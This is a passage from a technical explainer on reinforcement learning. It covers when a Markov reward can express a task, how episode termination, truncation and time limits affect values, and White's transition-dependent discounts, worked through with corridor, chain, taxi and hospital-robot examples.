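Another remedy is to give the agent more information. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sorts the counterexamples of Abel and colleagues into two kinds. In one, the designer distinguishes policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches. In the other, called entailment, one policy's value necessarily implies something about another's. The paper also reports that a simple method of adding states can resolve a counterexample. In the lamp task, Alice could let the state in each room record what the agent did in the other, and reward it for doing the opposite. But this changes the environment and gives the agent a larger set of policies to choose from.

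Some kinds of counterexample matter more than others. Few designers will care what an agent would do in a state it never enters. But it is ordinary to want exactly one of two things, and the problem in that case arises because the state doesn't show whether the other thing has happened.

The theorem is only that inexpressible tasks exist in some environments. Abel and Ho later restate it informally as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, each deterministic policy is one action, and Alice can make any set of them optimal by giving a reward of 1 for those actions and 0 for the rest.

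### Finding a reward, or proving there is none

For a given γ, Alice doesn't have to search for a reward by trial and error. Abel and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For a ranking of policies, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the discounted occupancy of every policy that Alice compares.
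2. Treat the rewards R as unknowns. For each policy i that she ranks above a policy j, require R·ρᵢ ≥ R·ρⱼ + ε. If she wants a tie, require the two values to be equal.
3. Find the rewards that make the margin ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, these rewards express the ranking. If it isn't, no reward does.

Without the margin ε, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy the constraints. In practice the rewards also need upper and lower limits, since doubling them all would double ε.

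When no reward exists, a short calculation can prove it. In the hospital example at γ = 0.4, Alice's ranking requires V(bp) − V(cp), V(cq) − V(bq) and V(cp) − V(cq) all to be positive. Add the first two and a fifth of the third. The rewards for the routes cancel, and what remains is

−0.04(P − Q) + 0.2 × 0.2(P − Q) = 0.

A sum of positive numbers can't be zero, so no reward satisfies all three requirements. Linear programming guarantees that a contradiction of this kind exists whenever the constraints have no solution.

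For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compare the good policies only with the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. With two good policies, four states and three actions, the fringe contains at most 16 policies. Comparing every good policy with every bad one becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

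Comparing the good policies with the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering the policy's value at any step. If every good policy has a higher value than every fringe policy, improving a good policy this way never leads out of the good set, because the first step out would land on the fringe and lower the value. The optimal policy it reaches is therefore good. Improving a bad policy leads to the same optimal policy, so it must pass through the fringe. The bad policy's value is therefore no higher than some fringe policy's, and lower than every good policy's.

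The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but a full ranking of all policies is very long when there are many states. The method also needs rewards that can take any value. If Alice can use only rewards of 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The constraints are linear only for a fixed γ, so Alice can run the program at several values of γ and keep one that works. In the hospital example, she would find a reward at every value she tried above ½ and none at or below it. Since occupancies are ratios of polynomials in γ, the values that work always form a finite number of intervals or isolated points, though a coarse search could miss a narrow interval.

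She can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their constraints. Abel and colleagues show that this can fail even when each environment separately has a reward that works. In their example, an action that keeps the agent where it is in one environment moves it to another state in the other. The example works only because rewards depend on the state alone. If rewards can depend on the action, giving 0 for the desired actions and −1 for the others works in both environments.

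### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also estimated how many tasks a Markov reward can express in small random environments. For each point on their graphs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used the linear program to check whether a Markov reward could express each one. By default, the environments had four states and three actions, γ was 0.95, and each set contained two policies. The researchers varied each of these four quantities, as well as the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies in a set differed from one another.

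In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed. More sets could be expressed under the looser reading than under the stricter one, and fewer could be expressed when the good policies differed more. This last result fits the lamp example. If two optimal policies differ in several states that both reach, then policies that follow one in some of those states and the other in the rest are also optimal, and Alice may have called them bad.

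They warn that the trends are likely to be specific to the environments they chose and may not hold in general. The stricter reading requires the good policies to be exactly the optimal ones. On that reading, the result on optimal sets shows that if rewards can depend on the action, whether a given set is expressible is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Any trend with γ would then have to come from random sampling, numerical error or a restriction on the rewards. On the looser reading, γ can affect whether a set is expressible, because the good policies may have different values.

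The fractions are also weak evidence about the tasks designers want, because the acceptable policies for a real task tend to share a purpose, such as reaching the same place by different routes, while two policies drawn at random usually have nothing in common.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed by the linear program. They used the grid with a goal square and a fire square, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose the safe action and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, Q-learning quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further from them. Abel and colleagues don't treat this as a failure of the usual reward,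 since the two rewards specify different objectives. The designed reward also had an advantage, because the program had computed it from the policies the agent was supposed to learn.

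## What ending an episode says about value

Besides the reward and the discount, a designer has to choose when an episode terminates, after which no further reward counts towards the return. An absorbing state usually represents termination. It gives no reward and leads only to itself, so its value v must satisfy v = 0 + γv. For γ below 1, the only solution is v = 0. At γ = 1, any v satisfies the equation, but the state's value is still 0 because its rewards add up to 0. Murphy reaches the same result by setting the return to 0 from the end of the episode onwards, and White by giving the last transition a discount of 0.

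Ending an episode is worth as much as continuing forever with a reward of 0 on every step. Any reward for finishing or penalty for failing comes on the last transition, and what follows is worth 0 in both cases. If an agent can quit at any time for a reward of 0, it should quit exactly when the best return it can expect from continuing is negative.

Whether the agent should seek or avoid the end of an episode depends on the sign of the other rewards. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, note that the absorbing state can represent a goal when all rewards are negative and an undesirable outcome when all are positive. They allow both signs because rewards of only one sign would make every state worse than the end, or every state better.

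### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward on every step. In a continuing task, each policy's value rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ).

The increase is the same for every policy, so the ranking doesn't change. In an episode that ends after T steps, the sum stops early and the increase is

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

If T is random, the expected value of γᵀ replaces γᵀ. A policy with longer episodes collects the constant more often, so adding the constant can change the ranking of policies.

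An agent in a corridor can walk to a goal and receive a reward of 5 on step 8, fall into a pit and receive −1 on step 1, or wander forever. The goal and the pit both end the episode, and all other rewards are 0. With γ = 0.95, the reward on step 8 has weight γ⁷, or 0.698, so walking to the goal has a value of 3.49. Adding a constant c to the reward on every step until the episode ends adds 6.73c to the value of walking to the goal, c to the value of falling into the pit, and 20c to the value of wandering.

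| Constant added to every step | Goal | Pit | Wandering | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.49 | −1 | 0 | Goal |
| −1 | −3.24 | −2 | −20 | Pit |
| +1 | 10.2 | 0 | 20 | Wandering |

Reaching the goal remains best for any constant between about −0.78 and 0.26. Below that range, each step is penalized so heavily that the agent should end the episode as soon as it can. Above it, the agent should never let the episode end.

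Designers often use a reward of −1 per step to make an agent finish quickly. In this corridor, that makes the pit the best choice because it is the quickest way out. The designer could keep the −1 and make the goal the best choice again by increasing either the pit's penalty from 1 to more than 2.24 or the goal's reward from 5 to more than 6.78.

The designer can restore the whole ranking by adding the constant in the absorbing state too, so that every policy collects it forever. Adding an extra γc/(1−γ), here −19, to the reward on the last transition has the same effect. The goal is then worth −16.5, wandering −20 and the pit −21, each 20 less than with no constant.

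Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies in both continuing and episodic tasks. In a continuing task, adding the same constant to every reward also preserves the ranking, so the designer can freely choose both the unit and the zero of the reward scale. In an episodic task, the designer can freely choose only the unit, unless every policy's episodes have the same length.

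### When the zero is arbitrary

Designers sometimes learn a reward function from people's judgements. They show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a function that gives the preferred clip a higher total reward. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so the judgements can't determine which constant is right.

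*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case where the fitted function is an advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state. A constant added to this function doesn't affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state, because it changes every action's score by the same amount. But if a designer uses the function as a reward and episodes vary in length, different constants can make different policies optimal, for example by changing whether ending the episode is desirable.

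To remedy this, the paper extends each finished episode with transitions from the absorbing state to itself, all with a reward of 0. Adding a constant to the other rewards then raises the total of a clip that ends early by less than that of a clip that continues, so the judgements help determine the constant. An advantage function's highest value in each state should be 0, and the fitted function came closer to this with the extra transitions than without them at every training set size. The paper suggests that poor results without these transitions may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to the same length.

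Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning, can cause a similar problem. In its standard form, the designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions sum to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The start state's potential is the same for every policy, so it can't affect their ranking. The other term shrinks to 0 in a task that never ends, but in an episodic task it depends on when and where the agent stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this can change which policy is optimal unless the final state has potential 0.

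The step reward of −1 in the corridor is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.95 and a potential of 20 in every state, shaping adds 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1 to each step. If the absorbing state has potential 0 instead, shaping adds −20 to the last step, which is the −1 plus the −19 that restored the ranking. The paper also notes that a designer may want to give up the guarantee of an unchanged policy for faster learning.

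### A constant discount as a chance of ending

As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, a constant discount gives the same expected value as an undiscounted task with a chance of 1−γ of ending after each step. The reason is that the agent collects the reward at time t only if the task has continued after each of the t steps before it, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward is therefore

Σₜ γᵗ · E[rₜ],

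which is the discounted value. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, an agent walking to the goal gets there before the task ends with probability 0.698. It then receives 5, so on average it receives 3.49.

Su and colleagues give the general construction. They multiply every transition probability by γ and send the remaining probability, 1−γ, to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. If the reward depends on the next state, they also divide the reward by γ, because the agent no longer receives it when the task ends on that transition.

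This also explains why adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task. The random ending comes after 1/(1−γ) steps on average whatever the agent does, so every policy collects the constant equally often. In the corridor, the agent can stop sooner by reaching the pit or the goal, so some policies can collect the constant more often than others.

Random endings already appear in Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. In these games, two players choose moves that together determine a payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, explains that every pair of moves also has some positive probability of ending the game. If s is the smallest of these probabilities and M is the largest payoff, the expected total is at most

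M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s.

Each round of updates to the estimated values multiplies the largest error by at most 1−s, so 1−s plays the role of γ in a discounted problem. The chance of ending can depend on the state and the moves, and a constant discount corresponds to a chance that is the same for all of them. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* deals with games that never end, where this argument does not apply.

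### Where the equivalence stops

The two versions have the same average return but different spreads. Suppose the corridor also has an exit that pays 3 on step 1. With discounting in a deterministic environment, walking to the goal has a certain return of 3.49, so even a very cautious agent should prefer it to 3. With a random ending, the agent gets 5 about 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, so a cautious agent might reasonably take the 3.

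Su and colleagues illustrate this with a single state that gives a reward of −0.2 per step, at γ = 0.9. The discounted return is always −2. With a random ending, the average return is also −2, but 10% of runs stop after one step with a return of −0.2, while 12% last more than 20 steps and return less than −4. They score the two versions with the entropic risk measure, which penalises variation in the return more heavily as a parameter β rises. As β rises, the discounted score stays the same while the random-ending score falls. Their formula implies that the random-ending score is minus infinity once β reaches about 0.53.

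Under this measure, a problem with a random ending has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as long as the optimal value is finite. If the problem uses discounting instead, the best action may also depend on how many steps have passed. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way to model a random ending when the designer cares about risk.

The two versions also give the agent different data. With discounting, the agent observes step 100 in every run, even though a reward there counts for little. With a 5% chance of ending after each step, only about 0.6% of runs get that far. Replacing a discount with random endings therefore keeps the same ranking of policies by expected return, but gives the agent much less data about late events.

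A random ending is convenient because the agent doesn't need to know how long the task has been running. If the task is still running after 50 steps, the expected time remaining is the same as at the start. A fixed limit of 20 steps gives the same average length as a 5% chance of ending on each step, but the agent's best action may be different on step 19, when it has only one step left after the current one.

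### Termination and truncation

Many training programs stop each episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task has no natural end. This is truncation, which stops data collection without ending the task. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post about a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes truncation from termination by whether the stopping condition is part of the task. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a goal or a time limit that is part of the task, but is truncated when it hits a limit that exists only to keep the agent from wandering in circles.

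The post also counts an episode as truncated when it stops because a robot has left its permitted area, if the boundary is only a physical restriction. Leaving the area could be termination in another task, for example if it meant falling off a table. A designer therefore can't tell termination from truncation only from the fact that the data stopped.

The distinction matters because most algorithms use bootstrapping, which means that they estimate a state's value partly from their own estimate for the next state. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate for s towards a target:

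- After a termination, the target is r, because nothing that follows counts.
- After any other transition, including one where a time limit stopped the data, the target is r + γv(s′).

A program that treats truncation as termination uses the reward r alone as the update target in both cases, so it assigns a value of 0 to whatever state the agent was in when time ran out.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step forever and all states look the same. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 100. If the program stops every 200 steps and treats each stop as an ending, one update in 200 has the target 1 instead of 1 + 0.99v. The estimate then settles where

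v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v,

which gives v ≈ 67. With a limit of 50 steps it would be about 34. In this example, treating the limit of 200 as an ending has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.985. If the reward were −1 per step, the estimate would be −67 instead of −100, so staying in the task would look less costly than it is.

In a larger environment, the error depends on where the agent is when time runs out, so it isn't equivalent to a single lower discount. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent that stays in its start state for a whole episode of T steps. To the agent, that state appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode. If the agent always left immediately, the chance would appear to be 0, so the state's transition probabilities seem to change with the agent's behaviour.

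### Two remedies for time limits

If the task itself lasts only T steps, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's observation. Situations that differ only in the time left then count as different states, so a Markov reward and policy can treat them differently. If the limit exists only for training, they recommend bootstrapping from the last state, as in the second target above. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

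Their simplest example of the first case has two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where every step gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts ten steps and there is no discount, jumping immediately gives a total of −8, while jumping on the last step gives 1. An agent that knows how much time is left can wait nine steps and then jump, but one that doesn't know does best to stay in A and get 0.

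Another example shows how the two remedies lead to different behaviour. In a grid with goals worth 50 and 20, each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and the episode stops after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three versions of Q-learning from random starting cells with γ = 0.99:

- The standard version treated the limit as an ending and did not observe the time. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
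- The version that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put.
- The version that bootstrapped past the limit always headed for the goal worth 50.

The last two are each correct for a different task. The standard version is wrong for both tasks, as its learned values show. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. Elsewhere, the agent bootstraps from the next cell on only two thirds of its moves, because the other third end an episode. Applying this repeatedly gives values of about 31, 20 and 12 for cells two, three and four moves from that goal. An agent four moves away can't reach the goal within three steps, yet the value of 12 makes the attempt look worthwhile. The values are also too low for a task without a limit, where a cell four moves from the goal would be worth about 45.

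Learning from complete returns avoids this problem, because an episode that never reaches the goal adds nothing from the goal to the estimate. Pardo and colleagues note that such methods still can't solve the example with states A and B unless the agent observes the time.

### Experiments on simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues also tested both remedies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training neural networks by reinforcement learning. They compared standard PPO with a version that received the remaining time as an input, using ten random seeds on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding this input improved performance on several tasks. At γ = 0.99, standard PPO often did as well at first but then stopped improving. They attribute this to better agents surviving until the limit more often. At γ = 1, standard PPO often failed badly.

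In one of these tasks, Hopper, a one-legged robot gets reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that knew the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, to cover a little more distance. This is good behaviour if the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, but not if the robot is supposed to keep going, because it would fall right after the limit.

To learn to keep going, agents trained on the same short episodes but bootstrapped past the time limit. In tests of up to a million steps on Hopper and a two-legged walker, they clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained with the default limit of 1,000 steps. On Hopper, an agent trained only on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

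They also designed a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another and earns a reward of 1 for each. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Bootstrapping again did much better. An agent that treats the time limit as an ending has little reason to prepare for the next target, because it learns that rewards often stop soon after it reaches the current one.

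Pardo and colleagues also studied experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Earlier researchers had found that a large store could seriously slow learning in a grid with a limit of 200 steps and a reward of −1 per step. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result over 30 seeds and showed that the size of the store made almost no difference once the algorithm bootstrapped at the limit. Their explanation is that the states where time runs out change as the agent improves, so old transitions record endings in places where the agent would no longer run out of time.

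These experiments show that the mistake can hurt performance, but agents that ignore the time often perform reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues give several reasons why. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the observations may contain clues about the time, such as the distance travelled, or γ may be low enough to make the error small. Bootstrapping also requires a reliable estimate for the state where the data stopped. If the agent only ever reaches that state at the limit, it never sees what comes next, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from a wide range of states.

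### How software reports an ending

Older versions of Gym, the library that became Gymnasium, used a single flag, "done", to mark the end of an episode. The cause was recorded elsewhere, but Farama Foundation found that many programs did not use that information. In July 2022 it checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, and only one handled time limits correctly. Newer versions return separate flags for termination and truncation, and Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* tells users to drop the next state's value only when the termination flag is on.

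The one correct tutorial was for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library whose environments return a discount after each step instead of a "done" flag. A discount of 0 means the task has ended, while at a time limit the discount can keep its usual value. The Farama Foundation considered this design but rejected it because old programs would have kept running without anyone noticing the mistake, and because Gym was supposed to describe only the environment, not the discount.

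## Discounts attached to transitions: one form for episodic and continuing tasks

A discount that a program reports after every step can also take values between 0 and its usual value, and it can depend on what has just happened. White builds a general description of tasks on this idea. The environment stays the same for every task, and a task has four parts:

- a set of policies to consider, such as all the policies that a particular neural network can represent
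- a reward r(s, a, s′)
- a discount γ(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition
- an interest function i(s), which gives the importance of each state for the task

Two robots in the same office can therefore share one environment, even if one has to reach the kitchen and the other the conference room.

Write γₜ for the discount on the transition at time t. The return is

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

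The return weights each reward by the product of the discounts on all earlier transitions. If every discount is the same, this is the usual discounted return. A discount of 0 on a transition excludes all later rewards from the return but doesn't affect that transition's own reward. A continuing task might use 0.99 everywhere, and an episodic task in the same environment would use 0 on the transitions that end an episode. White chose this form because it is convenient, while Pitis and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* later derived closely related forms from axioms about preferences.

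### A chain of three states

White's first example has three states in a row, s1, s2 and s3. The agent starts in s1 and can move left or right, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 1. Moving right from s3 completes the task. We assume that moving left in s1 leaves the agent where it is.

The traditional version adds an absorbing state after s3. This gives the right return, but the agent would stay in the absorbing state forever, so in practice a program has to move it back to the start. White removes the absorbing state, lets the move right from s3 lead to s1, and sets γ(s3, right, s1) = 0. An agent that always moves right then has the return

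−1 + 1·(−1) + 1·1·(−1) + 1·1·0·(−1) + … = −3.

Its value is −3 from s1, −2 from s2 and −1 from s3, the same as with the absorbing state. The agent then starts a new episode, but the rewards it collects there don't count towards this return.

In this chain, policies differ in value only because the discount on the last transition is zero. If it were 0.99, as on every other transition, the agent would receive −1 per step forever whatever it did, and every policy would be worth −100.

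A discount of 0 at termination also simplifies the learning algorithm. Updates that bootstrap can use the target r + γ(s, a, s′)v(s′) for every transition, instead of needing a separate one for terminations. Many algorithms also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states whose values are adjusted at each update. The algorithm multiplies this trace by the discount at every step, so a discount of 0 clears it at the end of an episode. Otherwise the programmer has to clear it in a separate step, which White describes as error-prone.

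### Why a discount on states needs extra states

Other formulations attach the discount to states. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), for example, applies a discount when the agent enters a state. In the chain, this can't represent the end of an episode correctly. White considers a policy that moves right with probability 0.75 and tries a zero on entering s1 or on entering s3. Solving the equations for both cases gives the following values:

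| Move | Correct value | Zero on entering s1 | Zero on entering s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from s3 (completes the task) | −1 | −1 | −4.11 |
| Right from s2 | −2.93 | −2.54 | −1 |
| Left from s2 | −6.04 | −1 | −4.11 |

A discount of zero on entering s1 gives the correct value for completing the task, but it also ends the episode whenever the agent steps back from s2. The best policy in s1 is then to keep moving left, for a return of −1, because the zero discount removes all later rewards. A discount of zero on entering s3 ends the episode one step too early. Once in s3, the agent does best to step back to s2 and enter s3 again, so it never completes the task.

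The remedy is to add a state s4 between s3 and s1, with a discount of 0 on entering it. The same method works in any finite environment. The designer adds one state for each transition (s, a, s′), gives it the discount γ(s, a, s′), and gives the original states a discount of 1. With n original states and |A| actions, the new environment has up to |A|n² + n states. White proves that every policy keeps its value in the original states. The agent spends half its time in the added states and divides the other half among the original states in the same proportions as before.

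Discounts on transitions therefore don't express more than discounts on states if the designer is free to add states. Their practical advantage is that they don't require those extra states. The formula gives 21 states for the chain, although one extra state is enough. The taxi problem described below has 2,000 states, so the formula adds four million per action in the worst case. Fewer are needed, since many transitions are impossible or have an ordinary discount.

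Adding states also causes trouble when several learners share an environment, because each discount function needs its own extra states. With function approximation, the designer has to make each added state look like the state that follows it. Otherwise the model uses some of its capacity to learn the value of an artificial state.

### Options and predictions as tasks

White shows that two existing ideas fit the same form. An option is a piece of behaviour that an agent can use as a single action, such as walking to the door. It consists of a policy, a set of states where the agent can start it, and a probability β(s) of stopping on reaching each state s. As a task, it has the discount

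γ(s, a, s′) = 1 − β(s′)

and an interest of 1 in the states where it can start and 0 elsewhere. If the option stops with probability ¼ on reaching some state, the discount on entering that state is 0.75. White also shows that if the discount on a transition is itself random, only its average matters for the expected return.

Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) point out in *Per-Decision Option Discounting* that options don't by themselves give an agent a longer horizon, because the environment's single discount factor still determines how far ahead the agent looks. They modify the options framework so that the horizon grows as the agent's actions last longer.

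A general value function is a prediction in the form of a value. Its reward is the quantity to predict and need not be something the agent should maximise. White's example is a taxi that predicts whether it will hit a wall. The discount is 0 when the taxi tries to move but stays in the same cell. Suppose this transition also gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0 and all other discounts are 1. The value is then the probability that the taxi ever hits a wall under its current policy. A discount that depended only on the cell couldn't mark the collision, because the taxi can also enter that cell without hitting anything.

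An agent can learn many such predictions from one stream of experience. Each has its own reward and discount, but all share the same states and transition probabilities.

### When repeated updates converge

Algorithms compute a policy's values by repeatedly replacing the estimate for each state with the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If every discount is at most some number b below 1, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most b, just as with a constant discount. According to *Dynamic Programming* (2024), this condition is enough for the standard results on optimal policies, although weaker conditions also work. The chain doesn't meet the stronger condition, because all but one of its discounts are 1.

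White makes weaker assumptions. The environment must be finite, the policy must have a unique stationary distribution, and the policy must have some chance of making a transition with a discount below 1. An agent that always moves left in the chain violates the last assumption. It stays in s1 forever at a discount of 1, so its return is minus infinity.

From these assumptions White concludes that every round of updates is a contraction, meaning that it brings the estimates closer to the correct values. The measure of error is a weighted average of the squared errors, and the weights can be the stationary distribution. White's conclusion is slightly too strong for one-step updates. An agent that always moves right spends a third of its time in each state. Suppose that only the estimate for s2 is wrong, and that it is off by 1. One round corrects s2 but moves the error to s1, which has the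 same weight, so the total error doesn't change. The next round removes the error, because the estimate for s1 affects s3 only through a discount of 0.

In the chain, three rounds of updates make the estimates correct whatever their initial values, even though a single round may not reduce the error. More generally, repeated updates converge if the policy keeps returning to transitions with a discount below 1. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) calls this type of requirement "eventual discounting".

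White's proof also covers another set of weights, the emphasis weighting, which avoids the problem. It gives more weight to states that the agent reaches from many others without a low discount along the way. For the policy that always moves right, the weights of s1, s2 and s3 are in the ratio 1:2:3. An error that passes from s2 to s1 then counts half as much at s1 as it did at s2, and every round reduces the weighted squared error by at least a third.

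The size of the contraction affects the error bound for function approximation. If one round multiplies the error by at most s, the final error is at most 1/(1−s) times the smallest error the model can achieve. White calculated s for a random policy in the taxi problem. It was 0.989 with episode endings and 0.990 with a constant discount of 0.99, so the multipliers are about 91 and 100. The parameter λ, which mixes one-step targets with longer returns, had a much larger effect, and at λ = 0.99 the multipliers fall to about 1.9 and 2.0.

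White's counterexample also concerns λ, although White introduces it as a difficulty with state-based discounting. It has two states and a constant discount of 0.99, with λ equal to 0.9 on entering one state and 0 on entering the other. One round of updates can increase the error under the stationary weights by 27%. Repeated updates still converge, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.982.

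### A taxi with a discount at the pickup

White demonstrates variable discounts in a five-by-five grid where a taxi must pick up a passenger at one platform and drive to another. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which gives 0. There is an additional penalty of 0.05 for a right turn, 0.1 for a left turn and 0.2 for going backwards, and these penalties double with a passenger on board. The direction the taxi faces at the pickup therefore affects the reward for the drive that follows.

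Treating the pickup as a subgoal, White compares three discounts there:

- A discount of 0.1 on the pickup transition, with 0.99 elsewhere, gives a trip with a total reward of −7.7. The taxi makes an extra turn on the way to the passenger and then needs only right turns.
- A discount of 0 on the pickup transition gives a trip with a total of −8. The taxi takes the route with the fewest turns to the passenger, but then has to make two left turns with the passenger on board.
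- A discount of 0 in any state where the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger on board gives no delivery at all. The taxi drives back and forth between the platform and the next cell.

The 0.1 is an example of soft termination, a small positive discount on a transition. With a discount of 0, policies that do equally well up to the pickup have the same value, no matter how much their later rewards differ. A small positive discount gives those later rewards some weight.

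The taxi keeps returning to the platform for the same reason that the agent in the chain kept moving left. Each return applies the zero discount again, which removes all later negative rewards from the return. Going back has a return of −2.6, which is higher than the return for driving to the destination. When the zero discount is on the pickup transition, going back to the platform doesn't apply it.

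The turn penalties that White lists don't fully explain the difference between 0.1 and 0. They add up to 0.15 before the pickup and 0.2 after it on the better route, and to 0.1 and 0.4 on the worse one. The better route's penalties are therefore 0.05 larger before the pickup and 0.2 smaller after it, so it should have the higher return only if the discount at the pickup is above about 0.25. The program may have used different penalties, since the published totals also imply larger ones.

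White also compared the policies over 5,000 runs of 100 steps each:

| Discount | Successful pickups and drop-offs | Cost of turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on the pickup transition | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| 0 on the pickup transition | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| 0 on the pickup state | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| Constant 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| Constant 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
| Constant 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

Soft termination reduced the penalty from turns by about 5% compared with a discount of zero on the same transition, and made almost no difference to the number of trips. The constant discounts did worse, especially 0.99. White attributes this to numerical imprecision, since the penalty for a turn is tiny next to an infinite sum of negative rewards. White argues that, in theory, a constant discount should lead to the same policy as soft termination.

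Constant discounts of 0.6 and below also failed, and numerical error may not be the only reason. At γ = 0.5, avoiding a −1 five steps from now raises the discounted return by only 0.03, less than the penalty for a right turn. The experiment is therefore evidence that a discount at a subgoal can make a good policy easier to compute, but it doesn't test whether a constant discount could express the task.

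### Rankings that need a variable discount

A simpler example does separate the two. Suppose the hospital robot can ask a nurse to check the dose (action a) or do without (action b). Either way, one step later it is in the same state X, where it gives the right dose (p) or the wrong dose (q). Alice ranks the four policies

bp ≻ ap ≻ aq ≻ bq.

She would rather not take up the nurse's time if the robot gets the dose right. But if the robot gets it wrong, she wants the nurse there to notice.

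No reward expresses this ranking at any constant discount. Let P and Q be the rewards for the right and wrong dose. They are the same after both actions, because X doesn't record whether the robot asked the nurse. Then

V(bp) − V(bq) = γ(P − Q) = V(ap) − V(aq).

Alice places both a policies strictly between the two b policies, so the left difference would have to be larger than the right one. A high enough γ solved the problem in the earlier hospital example because the long way and the short cut differed in length and in their chance of arriving. Here both actions take one step and always lead to X, so changing γ changes both sides equally.

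With a discount of 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b, Alice can express the ranking by giving a reward of 3 for asking the nurse, 10 for the right dose and 0 for everything else:

| Policy | Reward for the first action | Discounted reward for the dose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| bp: no check, right dose | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| ap: check, right dose | 3 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 4 |
| aq: check, wrong dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
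| bq: no check, wrong dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low discount after a makes the robot's choice of dose matter less once the nurse is checking it.

Of the 24 strict rankings of four policies, a constant discount allows 8 and a variable discount allows 12. Each first action has an interval that runs from its value with the worse dose to its value with the better one. With a constant discount, the two intervals have the same length, so they can lie apart or partly overlap, but neither can fit inside the other. Either interval can be the higher one and either dose can be the better one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rankings. With a variable discount, the lengths can differ, so either interval can also lie inside the other. With either dose as the better one, this adds 4 rankings.

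The other 12 rankings prefer the right dose after one action and the wrong dose after the other. These remain impossible, because

V(ap) − V(aq) = γ(a)(P − Q) and V(bp) − V(bq) = γ(b)(P − Q).

A non-negative discount can shrink the difference between p and q, even to zero, but can't change its sign. The XOR task remains inexpressible for the same reason.

Suppose the nurse gives the medicine herself when asked. A second dose would then be harmful, so Alice wants the robot to give a dose after b and none after a. A variable discount can't express this reversal. Alice would have to let X record whether the robot asked the nurse. That would also solve her original problem without a variable discount, but it changes the environment's states.

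If Alice cared only about the best policy, she wouldn't need a variable discount either, because the 0/−1 reward works at any constant γ above 0.

### Copying a variable discount with extra endings

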